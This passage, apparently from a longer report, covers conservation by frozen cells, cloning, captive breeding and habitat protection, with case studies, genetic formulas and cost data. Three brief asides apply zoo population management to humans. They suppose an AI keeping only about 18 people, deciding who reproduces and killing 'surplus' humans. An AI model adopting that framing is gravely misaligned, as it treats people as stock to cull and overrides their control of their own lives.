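A thawed skin cell will produce only more skin cells. To make an animal from it, scientists use *somatic cell nuclear transfer*, the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. They remove an egg's nucleus, which contains most of its DNA, and replace it with the skin cell or just the skin cell's nucleus. They then use an electric pulse or chemicals to start the egg dividing. If it develops into an embryo, they transfer it to a surrogate mother. Most of the eggs fail at some stage.

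When a species is very rare, both the egg and the surrogate usually have to come from a relative. These are some of the threatened animals that scientists have cloned from frozen cells in this way:

| Animal | Cells frozen | Clones born | Surrogate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur (a wild ox) | Early 1990s | 2001 | Domestic cow | Died within two days |
| Banteng (another wild ox) | 1980 | 2003 | Domestic cow | One lived for seven years |
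| Pyrenean ibex | 1999 | 2003 | Domestic goat or goat hybrid | Died within minutes |
| Przewalski's horse | 1980 | 2020 and 2023 | Domestic horse | Both foals survived |
| Black-footed ferret | 1988 | 2020 and 2023 | Domestic ferret | Two of the three clones bred |

The Pyrenean ibex was the first animal brought back from extinction, but its clone had a malformed lung and lived only a few minutes. Even a healthy clone would have had no mate, because all the frozen cells came from the last survivor, a female.

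Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia, is in a much better position. It disappeared from the wild in the 1960s, but zoos kept breeding it from about a dozen founders, and their horses have since returned to Mongolia. The two clones carry the DNA of a stallion whose genes had become rare among its living relatives. Frozen cells could restore some missing genetic variety to a population that zoos had already saved.

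### Fifteen ferrets from one freezer

The black-footed ferret is the clearest case of frozen cells helping a threatened animal. This North American predator, which eats mainly prairie dogs, had twice seemed extinct when a ranch dog led to the discovery of a last population near Meeteetse, Wyoming, in 1981. *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue*, by the conservation biotechnology non-profit Revive & Restore, reports that the government took the survivors into captivity to breed, and that for decades every ferret born in the programme descended from seven of them.

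Willa, a wild-caught female who was not one of the seven founders, had no living descendants when she died in 1988. The Frozen Zoo preserved her cells. A 2014 study found nearly three times as much genetic diversity in her genome as in the living population, so a clone of her that bred would in effect add an eighth founder.

In 2013, Revive & Restore and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service began working with the Frozen Zoo and the cloning company ViaGen. They received a permit in 2018 and started laboratory work the next year, using eggs from domestic ferrets. On 10 December 2020, a domestic ferret gave birth to Willa's first clone, Elizabeth Ann, 32 years after Willa died.

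Elizabeth Ann never bred. In 2022 vets had to remove her uterus after finding fluid in it. Another part of the uterus had not developed fully, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service does not think cloning caused that, since other black-footed ferrets have the same defect.

Noreen and Antonia, two more clones of Willa, were born in May 2023. Antonia mated with an ordinary black-footed ferret and had three kits in June 2024, two of which survived, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* reports that Antonia, Noreen and those two offspring produced four more litters in the summer of 2025, with six females and six males in total. By then Elizabeth Ann and Noreen had died.

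In late 2025, 15 ferrets in the breeding population carried Willa's genes, according to Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later*. That equals Antonia plus the two surviving kits from 2024 and the twelve from 2025.

This is a real success, but the frozen cells played only a small part in it. Willa's cells could produce only genetically identical females, which needed living males to mate with. Captive breeding had kept those males' ancestors going for 40 years. The clones also inherited a little DNA from the domestic ferrets that supplied the eggs, because *mitochondria*, the parts of a cell that release energy, have their own DNA and come from the egg. Only females pass mitochondria on, so breeders can remove the domestic ferret DNA by breeding from the clones' male descendants, but that takes more generations.

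The project also depended on the commercial cloning of pets and horses. Revive & Restore says no academic laboratory could have done the work at the necessary scale, whereas ViaGen had years of practice with domestic animals. ViaGen's other customers had paid to improve the technique that the conservationists used.

Willa's genes have not yet solved the species' problems in the wild. Wildlife managers returned ferrets to the Meeteetse area in 2016, but plague, which kills both ferrets and the prairie dogs they eat, broke out there in 2018 and again in 2023. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026) reports that survey teams spent a couple of hundred hours searching 4,000 to 5,000 acres in August 2026 and saw no ferrets. A few may have escaped notice. Drought probably contributed too, and banked ferret cells can't help with that. Revive & Restore is exploring whether it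 could give ferrets inherited resistance to plague.

### Thirty-nine rhino embryos and no calf

The last two northern white rhinos, a mother and daughter named Najin and Fatu, live under guard at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. Neither can carry a pregnancy and no male is alive, so the subspecies' survival depends entirely on frozen material and eggs from Fatu.

BioRescue, an international consortium, has collected those eggs since 2019. According to BioRescue, a laboratory in Italy fertilises them with sperm frozen from males that have since died, and the consortium stores the embryos in liquid nitrogen in Berlin and Cremona. It plans to use southern white rhinos, a closely related and much more numerous subspecies, as surrogate mothers. By August 2025 the team had collected eggs from Fatu 21 times, according to BioRescue (2025). Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances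 for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reports that the consortium had 39 embryos by April 2026.

The team first tested the method in 2023 with a southern white rhino embryo and achieved the first rhino pregnancy from in vitro fertilisation. IFLScience reports that the surrogate, Curra, died of a bacterial infection within an hour of falling ill. The team transferred its first northern white rhino embryo in July 2024, followed by others in December 2024 and May 2025. After the December attempt, mucus in the surrogate's uterus raised hopes of a pregnancy, but tests did not confirm northern white rhino DNA. Three more transfers followed in the second half of 2025. None of the six led to a lasting pregnancy, and the consortium has added two new surrogates.

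The six failed transfers suggest that success is not easy, but they are quite compatible with a method that works occasionally. If each transfer had a 10 percent chance of success, six in a row would fail about 53 percent of the time. If the chance were one in three, that would happen about 9 percent of the time. The team points out that human IVF took more than 100 attempts.

Fatu is the mother of all the embryos, so any calves would be at least half-siblings, and a herd of them would soon be badly inbred. BioRescue's partners in Osaka and Berlin are therefore trying to turn stem cells into working eggs. If they succeed, long-dead rhinos could become parents, including about a dozen whose cells are in the Frozen Zoo.

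The ferret was a far easier case. Domestic ferrets are cheap to keep, and a ferret pregnancy lasts about six weeks and often produces several kits, while a rhino pregnancy lasts about 16 months and produces one calf. The ferret team could also breed its clones with a healthy captive population, but the rhino team has two ageing females. Large, famous animals attract much more money than small ones, but some are also much harder to revive.

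### What the freezer leaves out

A frozen cell has to develop inside another animal, usually one of a related species. Ferrets, horses and wild cattle have domestic relatives that conservationists can use, but whales have none. In birds, the usual cloning method fails because the egg is mostly yolk and its nucleus is very hard to replace, so scientists are working on a method that starts with the cells that develop into eggs and sperm. A freezer may therefore hold healthy cells from a species that no one knows how to revive.

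Young animals also learn from older ones. Cranes learn where to migrate and many songbirds learn what to sing, and a frozen skin cell preserves none of this knowledge. BioRescue's scientists have said they want a calf to be born while Najin and Fatu are alive, so that it can grow up with other northern white rhinos. If the two die first, southern white rhinos will have to raise it, and although they may do it well, their habits will not be exactly the same.

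Humans would lose much more this way than rhinos would, because much more of what people do is learned. A child born from a frozen embryo would have no language or family unless somebody provided them. An upload made from an adult's brain might keep that person's language and memories, so it would be closer to storing an individual than a species' cells.

Frozen samples also stop evolving while everything around them continues to change. A wheat that resisted the fungi of 2008 may have no defence against those of 2108. Orchid seeds need particular fungi to germinate in the wild, and many plants depend on particular insects for pollination. A bank that stores these plants' seeds usually preserves none of the fungi or insects the plants need.

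Finally, somebody has to decide to use the samples, and storing them keeps that option open without making anyone more likely to take it. Keepers have to feed a zoo animal every day, and they notice when it is old and has no mate. Frozen cells can be stored for another year at little cost, so keepers can keep postponing the decision to revive them. Willa's cells had been in the tank for 25 years before anyone formed a partnership to clone her. In her case, conservationists already wanted more genetic diversity in the ferrets and had living ferrets to add it to. To revive an extinct species, a future keeper would have to pay for surrogates, years of failed attempts and then a habitat.

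### How many species have come back

Far more species are in storage than have ever been taken out of it. The Millennium Seed Bank, run by Kew in southern England, had seeds from 13 percent of the world's plant species in 2018, according to SCI, an industry body for applied chemistry. The Frozen Zoo holds cells from a thousand or more species and subspecies. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the American government agreed in June 2026 to bank genetic material from its endangered species with the "de-extinction" company Colossal.

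Scientists have used frozen cells to restore lost genetic variety to one threatened animal species, the black-footed ferret, and have cloned a few others. They have cloned only one extinct animal, and the clone lived for minutes.

Plants have done better. Interrupted brome, an English grass, disappeared from the wild in 1972 and returned to a nature reserve in 2004, thanks to seeds that botanists had saved. But they had also kept it growing in pots and gardens, so even this species was not revived from frozen seeds alone. Most projects that sow stored seeds in the wild reinforce a plant that still grows somewhere.

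Most of the thousands of stored species still exist outside the freezer, so nobody has needed to revive them, and the small share that has been revived is not a success rate. For orthodox seeds, genebanks' routine germination of stored samples is better evidence. Far fewer attempts have been made with animals, but frozen material has not yet produced a surviving Pyrenean ibex or northern white rhino, the two cases where the need has been greatest.

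Conservationists disagree about whether a species in storage has survived. The Red List, the standard international catalogue of threatened species, has a category called "extinct in the wild" for plants that people still grow in gardens. In 2019, a plant that existed only as seeds in a bank counted as extinct instead. Some botanists objected that live seeds can become a population again, and asked for the definition to change.

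## Captive breeding and small managed populations

Captive animals are already alive, so captive breeding avoids the main uncertainty about frozen storage, which is whether anyone can revive the stored material. But the animals die within years or decades, so the population lasts only if each generation breeds, and it may change over the generations. How fully captivity meets people's concern for a species (its *V*) therefore depends on whether the first captives have descendants and what those descendants are like.

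### How zoos run a breeding programme

Every animal in a managed population descends from the population's *founders*, which usually came from the wild. A few dozen unrelated founders would be ideal, but conservationists often begin when hardly any animals remain, as with the black-footed ferret, which had only seven founders.

A coordinator keeps a *studbook*, which records each animal's parents, birth, moves and death. From these records, software calculates the *kinship* of any two animals, which is the chance that two copies of the same gene, one picked at random from each animal, descend from a single ancestral copy. Kinship is a quarter for full siblings, an eighth for half-siblings and zero for unrelated founders. An animal's average kinship with the whole living population is its *mean kinship*.

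An animal with low mean kinship carries genes that few others have, so the coordinator wants it to breed. Its best mate is another animal with low mean kinship that is not a close relative. Animals whose genes are already common breed less, or not at all.

The best mate is often in another zoo, so zoos lend and exchange animals, sometimes across borders. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, suggest that Brexit and the Covid pandemic recently made this harder in Europe.

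Coordinators also have to prevent births, because a zoo with full enclosures cannot house the young. Keepers separate males from females or give them contraceptives. Williams and Hoffman (2009), in *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs*, found published trials of effective contraceptives in 55 kinds of mammal. Hoofed animals generally tolerated them well, but carnivores had side effects, including disease of the reproductive organs. Researchers had shown that fertility returned afterwards in only 19 species, and had not clearly tested this in most of the others. A young female given contraceptives may therefore be unable to breed when the programme needs her to.

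### How many animals a population needs

Small populations lose genetic diversity by chance, because some animals leave no young and their rarer gene variants disappear with them. Conservationists predict the loss with a short formula:

*H*(*t*)/*H*(0) = (1 − 1/(2*Ne*))ᵗ

*H* is *heterozygosity*, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene in the population differ, and *t* is the number of generations. *Ne* is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. *Ne* animals carry 2*Ne* copies of each gene, so two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2*Ne* chance of coming from the same parental copy, which would make them identical. Heterozygosity therefore falls by that fraction every generation.

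Zoos commonly aim to keep 90 percent of the original diversity for 100 years, rather than the 200 years that the biologist Michael Soulé and colleagues proposed in a 1986 paper on zoos as a "millennium ark". Setting the left side of the formula to 0.9 gives the *Ne* needed to meet the 100-year goal. Animals that breed late need a smaller population, since fewer generations pass in a century.

| Generation length | Generations in 100 years | *Ne* needed to keep 90 percent |
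|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 | 95 |
| 10 years | 10 | 48 |
| 20 years | 5 | 24 |
| 27 years (roughly that of humans) | 3.7 | 18 |

By this standard, an AI that wanted only a genetically viable group of humans could keep very few of them. An *Ne* of about 18 would be enough for a century, and about 176 for a thousand years. But the standard is not demanding, because it allows a population to lose 10 percent of its heterozygosity. After that loss, the average animal is almost as inbred as the offspring of two half-siblings.

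The number of living animals usually has to be well above *Ne*, because some animals never breed and others have many young. If the sexes breed in unequal numbers, *Ne* is at most 4 × breeding males × breeding females ÷ (breeding males + breeding females). Ten breeding males and 90 breeding females give an *Ne* of at most 36. *Pedigree analysis in the mhorr gazelle (Nanger dama mhorr)*, a study of a captive antelope's studbook, found that 41 percent of the males that reached maturity left offspring, against 70 percent of the females. At those rates, 100 adult males and 100 adult females would have an *Ne* of about 103, and differences in family size would reduce it further.

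The formula counts only the diversity lost after capture, but some is lost in the capture itself. A group of *n* unrelated founders carries on average 1 − 1/(2*n*) of the wild population's heterozygosity, so the ferrets' seven founders began with about 93 percent. Rare gene variants disappear faster than heterozygosity does, and one of them might protect against a future disease. The formula also leaves out epidemics, harmful mutations, runs of male births and what animals learn from each other. It doesn't show whether natural selection is making a population tamer, which could happen even if the population keeps 90 percent of its diversity.

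### Surplus animals

About half of all giraffe calves are male, but one bull can father the calves of a whole herd. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe whose genes were already common in the European breeding programme. Staff dissected him in front of visitors and fed much of him to the lions. A British wildlife park had offered to take him, but Copenhagen Zoo thought that any free place should go to a giraffe with rarer genes.

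Marius's death barely reduced the genetic diversity that the programme measures, because his relatives carried the same genes. The programme protects giraffes as a population, and how well it protects any one giraffe depends on that animal's pedigree. An AI could manage a human population the same way. It could decide who had children and kill people whose siblings had already had enough children, and the population would still meet its genetic target.

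Zoos kill surplus animals because they lack space. Marcus Clauss, senior author on the study by Meireles and colleagues, told the news agency dpa that killing would probably be unnecessary "if I could constantly build new enclosures" (The Sunday Guardian, *Targeted killings needed to limit ageing zoo populations, study warns*, 2026). An AI with far more room than a zoo might therefore have no surplus humans, if it were willing to use that room for them.

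Most zoos prefer contraception to killing, especially for mammals. Meireles and colleagues studied the long-term effect of this preference in 774 mammal populations in North American and European zoos between 1970 and 2023. Each population was a species or subspecies in one region, with at least 150 animals recorded over the period.

| | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Populations studied | 361 | 413 |
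| Had died out in the region's zoos by 2023 | 14% | 3% |
| Of the rest: share of females breeding was falling | 49% | 68% |
| Of the rest: no breeding females left | 15% | 7% |
| Of the rest: fewer than 150 living animals | 79% | 63% |

On average, these populations have aged steadily for 50 years. This is partly because good care helps most zoo mammals outlive their wild relatives, and partly because any growing population ages as its growth slows. But birth rates have fallen too, and the trend is no better among the species that zoos give high priority. The share of females breeding was shrinking in 76 percent of high-priority populations in North America and 79 percent of those in Europe. Other animals may also be in difficulty, since *Ex situ population dynamics of Brazilian parrots* found generally low or negative population growth among the parrots it covered.

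Breeding late has a genetic advantage. If an antelope population's generation length rises from five years to ten, the effective population size (*Ne*) it needs falls from 95 to 48. But a female that waits may lose the ability to breed. Williams and Hoffman cite studies of white rhinos and African elephants in which females that had never given birth developed disease of the reproductive organs and became infertile sooner. An old population also recovers slowly from an epidemic, because few of its members can still breed.

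Meireles and colleagues therefore recommend letting more animals breed and killing some of the offspring. They point out that zoo predators eat slaughtered animals anyway, so the total number of deaths need not rise. All but one of the researchers work for zoos or are closely involved with them. In their data, hoofed mammals had the fewest old animals and the most breeding females, possibly because zoos are readier to kill surplus hoofed animals or sell them to private owners, but the records did not distinguish deliberate killing from other deaths. Some countries forbid killing healthy zoo animals to control numbers, and public anger deters many zoos elsewhere. Zoos could instead give more space to fewer species, though that would mean giving up on the others.

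### Genetic adaptation to captivity

A nervous deer may escape wolves in a forest, but in a zoo it may break its neck against a fence. If nervousness is partly heritable, calmer deer will leave more young in the zoo, and after some generations the herd will be calmer. This is natural selection, and it can happen even if nobody intends to breed tame deer.

Williams and Hoffman set out an equation by the geneticist Richard Frankham for the size of this effect:

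*GA* ≈ *S* × *h*² × [1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᵗ⁻¹], where *r* = 1 − 1/(2*Ne*)

*GA* is the genetic change in how well animals reproduce in captivity after *t* generations. *S* measures how strongly captivity favours some animals over others, and *h*² is the share of the differences between animals that is inherited. The bracket contains one term for each generation, and the terms shrink because selection has less effect as genetic diversity declines.

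Keeping diversity conflicts with limiting adaptation to captivity because *r* appears in both formulas. A large population keeps more diversity and so adapts to captivity faster. Frankham therefore recommends dividing a captive population into small, isolated groups, but by the equation this doesn't help much. Over 20 generations, the bracket comes to 19.0 for an *Ne* of 95 and 16.5 for an *Ne* of 24. The smaller group adapts only 13 percent less but keeps 66 percent of its diversity instead of 90. Halving the number of generations at an *Ne* of 95 reduces the bracket far more, to 9.8. This supports Williams and Hoffman's conclusion that a species should spend as few generations in captivity as possible. If it can't return to the wild soon, they recommend delaying reproduction and then using frozen sperm, eggs or embryos, which allow an animal to become a parent long after it has died.

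Animals can adapt to captivity quickly. In one experiment that Williams and Hoffman describe, fruit flies took only eight generations to double their reproductive fitness in captivity relative to wild flies. Steelhead trout seem to change within a single generation.

For *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026) caught adult steelhead as they returned from the sea to the Siletz River in Oregon. Some had grown up in the river. The others had wild parents but had spent their first year in a hatchery. The researchers made 15 sets of crosses, each with one male and one female from both the hatchery group and the wild group. Every female mated with both males, so each set produced four families. All the young grew up in identical conditions, and the researchers measured gene activity in two from each family, or 120 fish.

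The activity of 385 genes differed between fish with two hatchery parents and fish with two wild parents. About three-quarters of these genes were more active in the hatchery fish's offspring, and many affect growth, immunity, metabolism or behaviour. If the parents' own condition had caused these differences without any inherited change, the young of a hatchery mother and a wild father should have differed from those of a wild mother and a hatchery father. Only five genes differed in activity between those two groups. The most likely explanations are that the hatchery had selected for certain genes or had caused heritable changes in gene regulation.

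Differences in gene activity do not show that the fish were worse off, and the evidence for that comes mainly from another Oregon river, the Hood. Christie and colleagues report that steelhead there with one generation of hatchery ancestry left 15 percent fewer offspring than wild fish when breeding in the river, but nearly twice as many when breeding in captivity. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* also found that the young of hatchery fish grew faster in a hatchery than the young of wild fish, but survived less well in the wild.

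Trout may be an extreme case. A female lays thousands of eggs and most of the young die, so selection can be severe, whereas there is little selection in a zoo that raises nearly every gorilla born there. Other captive animals do change, but the causes are less clear. Houbara bustards, which are large desert birds, laid more eggs and produced more and better sperm the more generations their line had spent in captivity, according to *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard*, which could not separate genetic causes from others. *The Cranial Morphology of the Black-Footed Ferret* found that captive ferrets' skulls differ from wild ferrets' skulls, in some respects, by more than wild ferrets' skulls differ from those of two closely related species. Diet may account for some of the difference, and a ferret raised on prairie dogs might have a more normal skull.

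### How zoo birds lost a song and relearned it

The regent honeyeater is a songbird from south-eastern Australia with perhaps 250 adults left in the wild. Young males learn to sing from older males other than their fathers. Zoos began breeding the species in 1995 with nestlings that had not yet learned the song. They later raised young males together, away from adults, and the young birds seem to have learned to sing from each other.

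Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, compared recordings of 12 zoo-bred males with those of wild males. The zoo birds' songs were unlike those of any wild group, past or present, and had fewer syllables and fewer kinds of syllable. Of 146 wild males whose songs the team could classify, 27 percent did not sing the normal song of their region. Eighteen sang the song of another species, and these males tended to live where other honeyeaters were scarce.

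A wild male with an abnormal song had about a tenth of the odds of having a mate that a male with the normal song had. Isolation may explain part of this, since a male with no older males to learn from may also have few females nearby. Once a pair had nested, the male's song made no difference to whether they raised young. The team did not measure whether zoo-bred males had the same difficulty after release. But *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* reports that zoo-bred females prefer the songs of zoo-bred males, so zoo-bred and wild birds may be reluctant to mate with each other.

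In 2020, zoos began teaching young birds the song that was then normal in the Blue Mountains, west of Sydney. They played recordings and housed the birds near two wild males that had joined the zoo population in 2019. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues found in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (2024) that a version with half as many syllables had spread from 5–10 percent of wild Blue Mountains males to 50–75 percent. By 2021 nobody could find a wild bird that sang the full song. Crates, Appleby and colleagues report in *Conserving avian vocal culture* (2025) that zoo-bred males are now its only living source and that conservationists plan to release some of them.

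Captivity therefore destroyed the birds' culture and later preserved it. The difference came from how the zoos raised young birds and from two adult males who still knew the song. The wild birds' mating preferences may be more flexible than they first seemed, because males with the short song had less trouble finding mates once that song became common.

### Captive breeding as a last resort

Zoos' early successes with species such as the ferret encouraged many other breeding programmes. Snyder, Derrickson and colleagues warned in *Limitations of captive breeding in endangered species recovery* (1996) that conservationists were turning to captivity too soon. They listed seven problems. Many captive populations could not sustain themselves, many releases failed, and programmes were expensive. Animals became domesticated and caught diseases. Institutions struggled to keep programmes going for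 decades. Captive breeding could also take the place of other ways of saving a species, including protecting its habitat.

Snyder and colleagues thought captive breeding was crucial for some species that had no alternative in the short term. But they argued that a falling population alone did not justify it, and that conservationists should study every option in the field first. They wanted captivity to be a last resort because the animals would inevitably change there.

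Later evidence supports several of these warnings. Some zoo populations have died out or stopped breeding, and trout and honeyeaters have changed in captivity. Releases of captive animals also fail more often than moves of wild ones. Williams and Hoffman cite a review in which 13 percent of projects with captive-born animals succeeded, against 31 percent of those with wild-born animals. In two other reviews, the success rates were 38 against 75 percent and 50 against 71 percent. The wide range suggests that the reviewers counted different projects or defined success differently, but captive animals did worse in all three reviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair to captive breeding, because a species with no animals left in the wild can return only from captivity, and such species are often the hardest to save.

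### The California condor

Noel Snyder, lead author of the 1996 warnings, had worked on one of the best-known successes of captive breeding, the California condor. Only 22 condors were alive in 1982. Six of the last 15 wild birds disappeared in the winter of 1984–85, and the American government decided to capture the rest.

The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued to stop the capture of the remaining wild condors. It feared, among other things, that the condor's habitat would be harder to defend once no condors lived there. The society lost on appeal, and in April 1987 biologists caught the last wild condor, bringing the captive population to 27.

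A wild condor pair normally raises at most one chick every two years. But if keepers take the egg away, the female often lays another, so keepers could hatch two or three chicks from a pair in one season. They fed some chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors to keep them from becoming attached to people. Releases began in 1992. Some of the young birds landed on buildings or hit power lines, so keepers trained them to avoid poles and housed them with older condors.

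By the end of 2024 there were more than 550 condors, about two-thirds of them in the wild. Without captivity the species would very probably be extinct, but captive breeding did not remove the threat from lead. Condors still die of lead poisoning from bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat. Biologists regularly recapture wild birds to test their blood and treat them, and California has banned lead ammunition for hunting.

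During the rescue, keepers treated the captured California condors for parasites, and a louse that lived only on that species seems to have died out as a result. Few people noticed, and the keepers' concern for condors evidently did not extend to everything that lived on them.

### Extinctions that captivity prevented

Friederike Bolam and colleagues tried to count such successes in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021). They asked experts how likely each species on a list of threatened species was to have died out without conservation. From the answers, they estimated that conservation prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions between 1993 and 2020. Ten bird and five mammal species died out or probably died out in that period, so the total would have been about three to four times as high without conservation.

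Ex situ conservation helped save 20 of the 32 birds and 9 of the 16 mammals in the higher estimate, or 60 percent of the species. These species usually received other help too, such as legal protection or the removal of invasive predators, so captivity may not have saved them alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the help, and experts who work on a species may overrate their own efforts. But the condor and a few others had no wild population for a time, and it is hard to see what besides captivity could have saved them.

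Donal Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Extinct in the wild*, tracked species that survived only in captivity or cultivation. Ninety-five animal and plant species have been in this position since 1950. Twelve have returned to the wild and 11 have gone extinct. The other 72 (33 animals and 39 plants) still depend entirely on people. Most of the animals descend from few founders, and their populations are too small to be secure.

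The Guam rail, a flightless bird, is one of the 12. Brown tree snakes, which people had accidentally brought to Guam, ate almost all the rails. Biologists caught the last few in the 1980s and later released their descendants on two nearby islands, because the snakes still infest Guam. The Catarina pupfish, by contrast, died out. The Mexican spring where it lived dried up in the 1990s as farmers pumped out the groundwater, and the last captive fish died in 2014.

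Most of these species have neither returned to the wild nor gone extinct, and some have been in captivity for decades. The almost equal numbers of returns and extinctions therefore do not mean that a captive species has an even chance. What happens to a species depends largely on whether somebody removes the original threat or finds it somewhere else to live.

### Which animals zoos keep

The Potosí pupfish, which came from the same spring as the Catarina pupfish, is still alive in British aquariums. *Taking stock* (Lennon, Pernetta and colleagues, 2026) counted the vertebrates in 113 institutions, or 92 percent of the members of the British and Irish zoo association. The pupfish was one of six species there that are extinct in the wild. Four of the others are also fish, and the sixth is the Socorro dove, which once lived on a Mexican island and had 19 birds in the collections.

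Such species are a very small part of what zoos keep. The 113 institutions held 106,240 vertebrates of 2,629 species. About a fifth of those species are threatened, and they account for 28.5 percent of the animals.

| | Species | Share of species threatened | Animals | Share of animals threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 529 | 31% | 15,898 | 27% |
| Birds | 715 | 17% | 16,669 | 22% |
| Reptiles | 384 | 30% | 4,269 | 37% |
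| Amphibians | 130 | 27% | 5,001 | 49% |
| Fish | 871 | 12% | 64,403 | 28% |

Two in five amphibian species are threatened worldwide, a higher proportion than in any other class of vertebrates, yet amphibians make up only 5 percent of zoo animals. They need specialised, expensive tanks, and visitors find them less appealing than large mammals. Most zoos get most of their income from visitors, so visitors' preferences influence which species zoos keep, just as public taste affects government spending on wildlife. But visitors' money also supports animals that few people would fund through taxes or donations.

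Zoos tend to keep larger groups of threatened species than of others, with averages of 55 and 35 animals per species respectively. But a few very large fish populations raise these averages, and the typical group is much smaller. Half of the threatened mammal species had 11 animals or fewer in all British collections combined, and half of the threatened reptiles had 6 or fewer. Groups this small could not meet the 90 percent target by themselves, even for most long-lived animals. Many of them belong to larger European programmes, however, so their prospects also depend on animals in other countries.

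Some of the remaining animals have a conservation role even though their species are not listed as globally threatened. The zoos had 69 European wildcats, a species that is secure in Europe as a whole but nearly gone from Britain. British zoos have also bred water voles and pine martens for release. However, *Up to Standard*, a study of inspections of British zoos, found that returning animals to the wild was the conservation measure the zoos carried out least.

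## What storage, captivity and habitat cost

Freezing a whole species usually costs less than keeping it in zoos, which in turn costs less than protecting its habitat. The pessimistic argument relies on this order. But a single animal often costs more to keep in a zoo than in a reserve, because the zoo has to supply food that an animal such as a rhino would find for itself in the reserve.

### Set-up, upkeep and opportunity cost

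Each option has a set-up cost, a yearly upkeep cost and an opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of a freezer or an enclosure is close to zero because it takes up so little land, but for a reserve on good farmland it may be the largest of the three.

Howell, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking*, estimated the cost of keeping a closed colony of captive koalas in Australia for 100 years. The colony would need 223 koalas to retain 90 percent of the wild population's genetic diversity. The first year would cost A$5.2 million, or nearly A$24,000 per koala, partly because keepers have to grow eucalyptus for them. The whole century would cost A$73 million, with future spending discounted by 4 percent a year. At that rate a dollar due in 100 years counts as about two cents, so the actual bills would add up to far more.

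Frozen sperm could make the colony much smaller by limiting inbreeding. In the koala model, keepers fertilise each new generation of females with sperm from the founding males, and after *t* generations the level of inbreeding is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − (1/2)ᵗ) ÷ (2*Ne*)

where *Ne* is the effective number of founding males. As the generations pass, (1/2)ᵗ shrinks towards zero, so inbreeding levels off at 1/(2*Ne*). With five founding males it never exceeds a tenth, and the colony keeps 90 percent of its diversity for as long as the sperm lasts. Seventeen live koalas would then be enough. The century would cost A$10.6 million, about half of it for freezing and laboratory work.

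This saving is hypothetical because it depends on every attempt at fertilisation succeeding, and scientists still can't freeze koala sperm reliably. Research to develop a similar method for the black-footed ferret cost US$4.2 million. Storing sperm without keeping a colony is cheaper still. Howell and colleagues estimate that a zoo or wildlife hospital could start collecting and freezing koala sperm for A$187,000 in the first year and A$47,000 a year after that, which is about what two captive koalas cost in their first year.

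The set-up cost of a reserve depends heavily on who owns the land. The Inter-American Development Bank's *National Level Costs of Implementing 30x30 in Latin America and the Caribbean* reports that governments in the region can often create marine reserves for under $1 million per country, because they don't have to buy the area. On land, they can save money by using donated or government property. But a government that turns its own forest into a reserve still gives up the timber and any farming the land could have supported. Conservation budgets don't include this loss, so comparing budgets alone underestimates the cost of habitat.

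### Cost per animal and cost per species

In 1995, Andrew Balmford, Nigel Leader-Williams and Michael Green compared zoos with reserves for nine genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals. They estimated reserve costs from the budgets of well-protected reserves, and zoo costs from the zoos' own estimates of upkeep and the prices of schemes that let people "adopt" an animal. Protecting animals in the wild consistently cost less per animal than keeping them in zoos, and the wild populations grew about as fast as established captive ones.

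Balmford and his colleagues had little data, and reserve budgets don't include the opportunity cost of the land. They thought captive breeding might be better value for smaller animals, and still worthwhile for large mammals with only one or two vulnerable wild populations. For other large mammals, they suggested that zoos could do more by paying for work in the field than by starting new breeding programmes.

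Twenty years later, Dalia Conde and colleagues seemed to find the opposite when they estimated costs for 841 endangered species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, each living at a single site. According to a statement from CPSG, a conservation planning group within the organisation that compiles the Red List, protecting and managing the habitats would cost over $1 billion a year, or about $1.3 million per species. Keeping populations in zoos would cost $160 million, or about $190,000 per species.

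Both results can be true because one is a cost per animal and the other a cost per species. In 2022, the New South Wales government promised A$193 million for koalas over five years, or about A$39 million a year. If 10,000 wild koalas benefited, that would be less than A$4,000 each a year, a sixth of what a captive koala costs in its first year. But two years of that spending would pay for the 223-koala colony for a century. The colony costs less in total because a zoo programme can stop at a few hundred animals, while a reserve has to support however many live there.

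The two studies also covered very different animals. *Meeting the Aichi targets* (Funk, Conde and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the costs for the 841 species. Among these, 79 percent of the mammals, 92 percent of the birds, and all the reptiles and amphibians weigh less than a kilogram.

| | Species | Habitat: median cost per species per year | Zoo population: cost per species per year |
|---|---|---|---|
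| Amphibians | 502 | $940,000 | about $10,000 |
| Birds | 165 | $980,000 | $340,000 |
| Mammals | 157 | $580,000 | roughly $600,000 |
| Reptiles | 17 | $300,000 | about $10,000 |

The zoo cost for mammals is an average, calculated by subtracting the other groups' costs from the total. It is close to the median cost of protecting a mammal's habitat, even though most of these mammals are small. Captivity looks so cheap overall mainly because 60 percent of the species are amphibians, which live in tanks. Zoo costs would be much higher for the large mammals that Balmford's team studied.

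Habitat costs vary even more, from about $6,000 to $30 million a year. At the bottom of that range, protecting a species' only home costs less than keeping it in a tank. Nearly a quarter of the sites have between 2 and 22 of the listed species, so paying for each site only once reduces the habitat bill to $791 million, which is still about five times the zoo bill.

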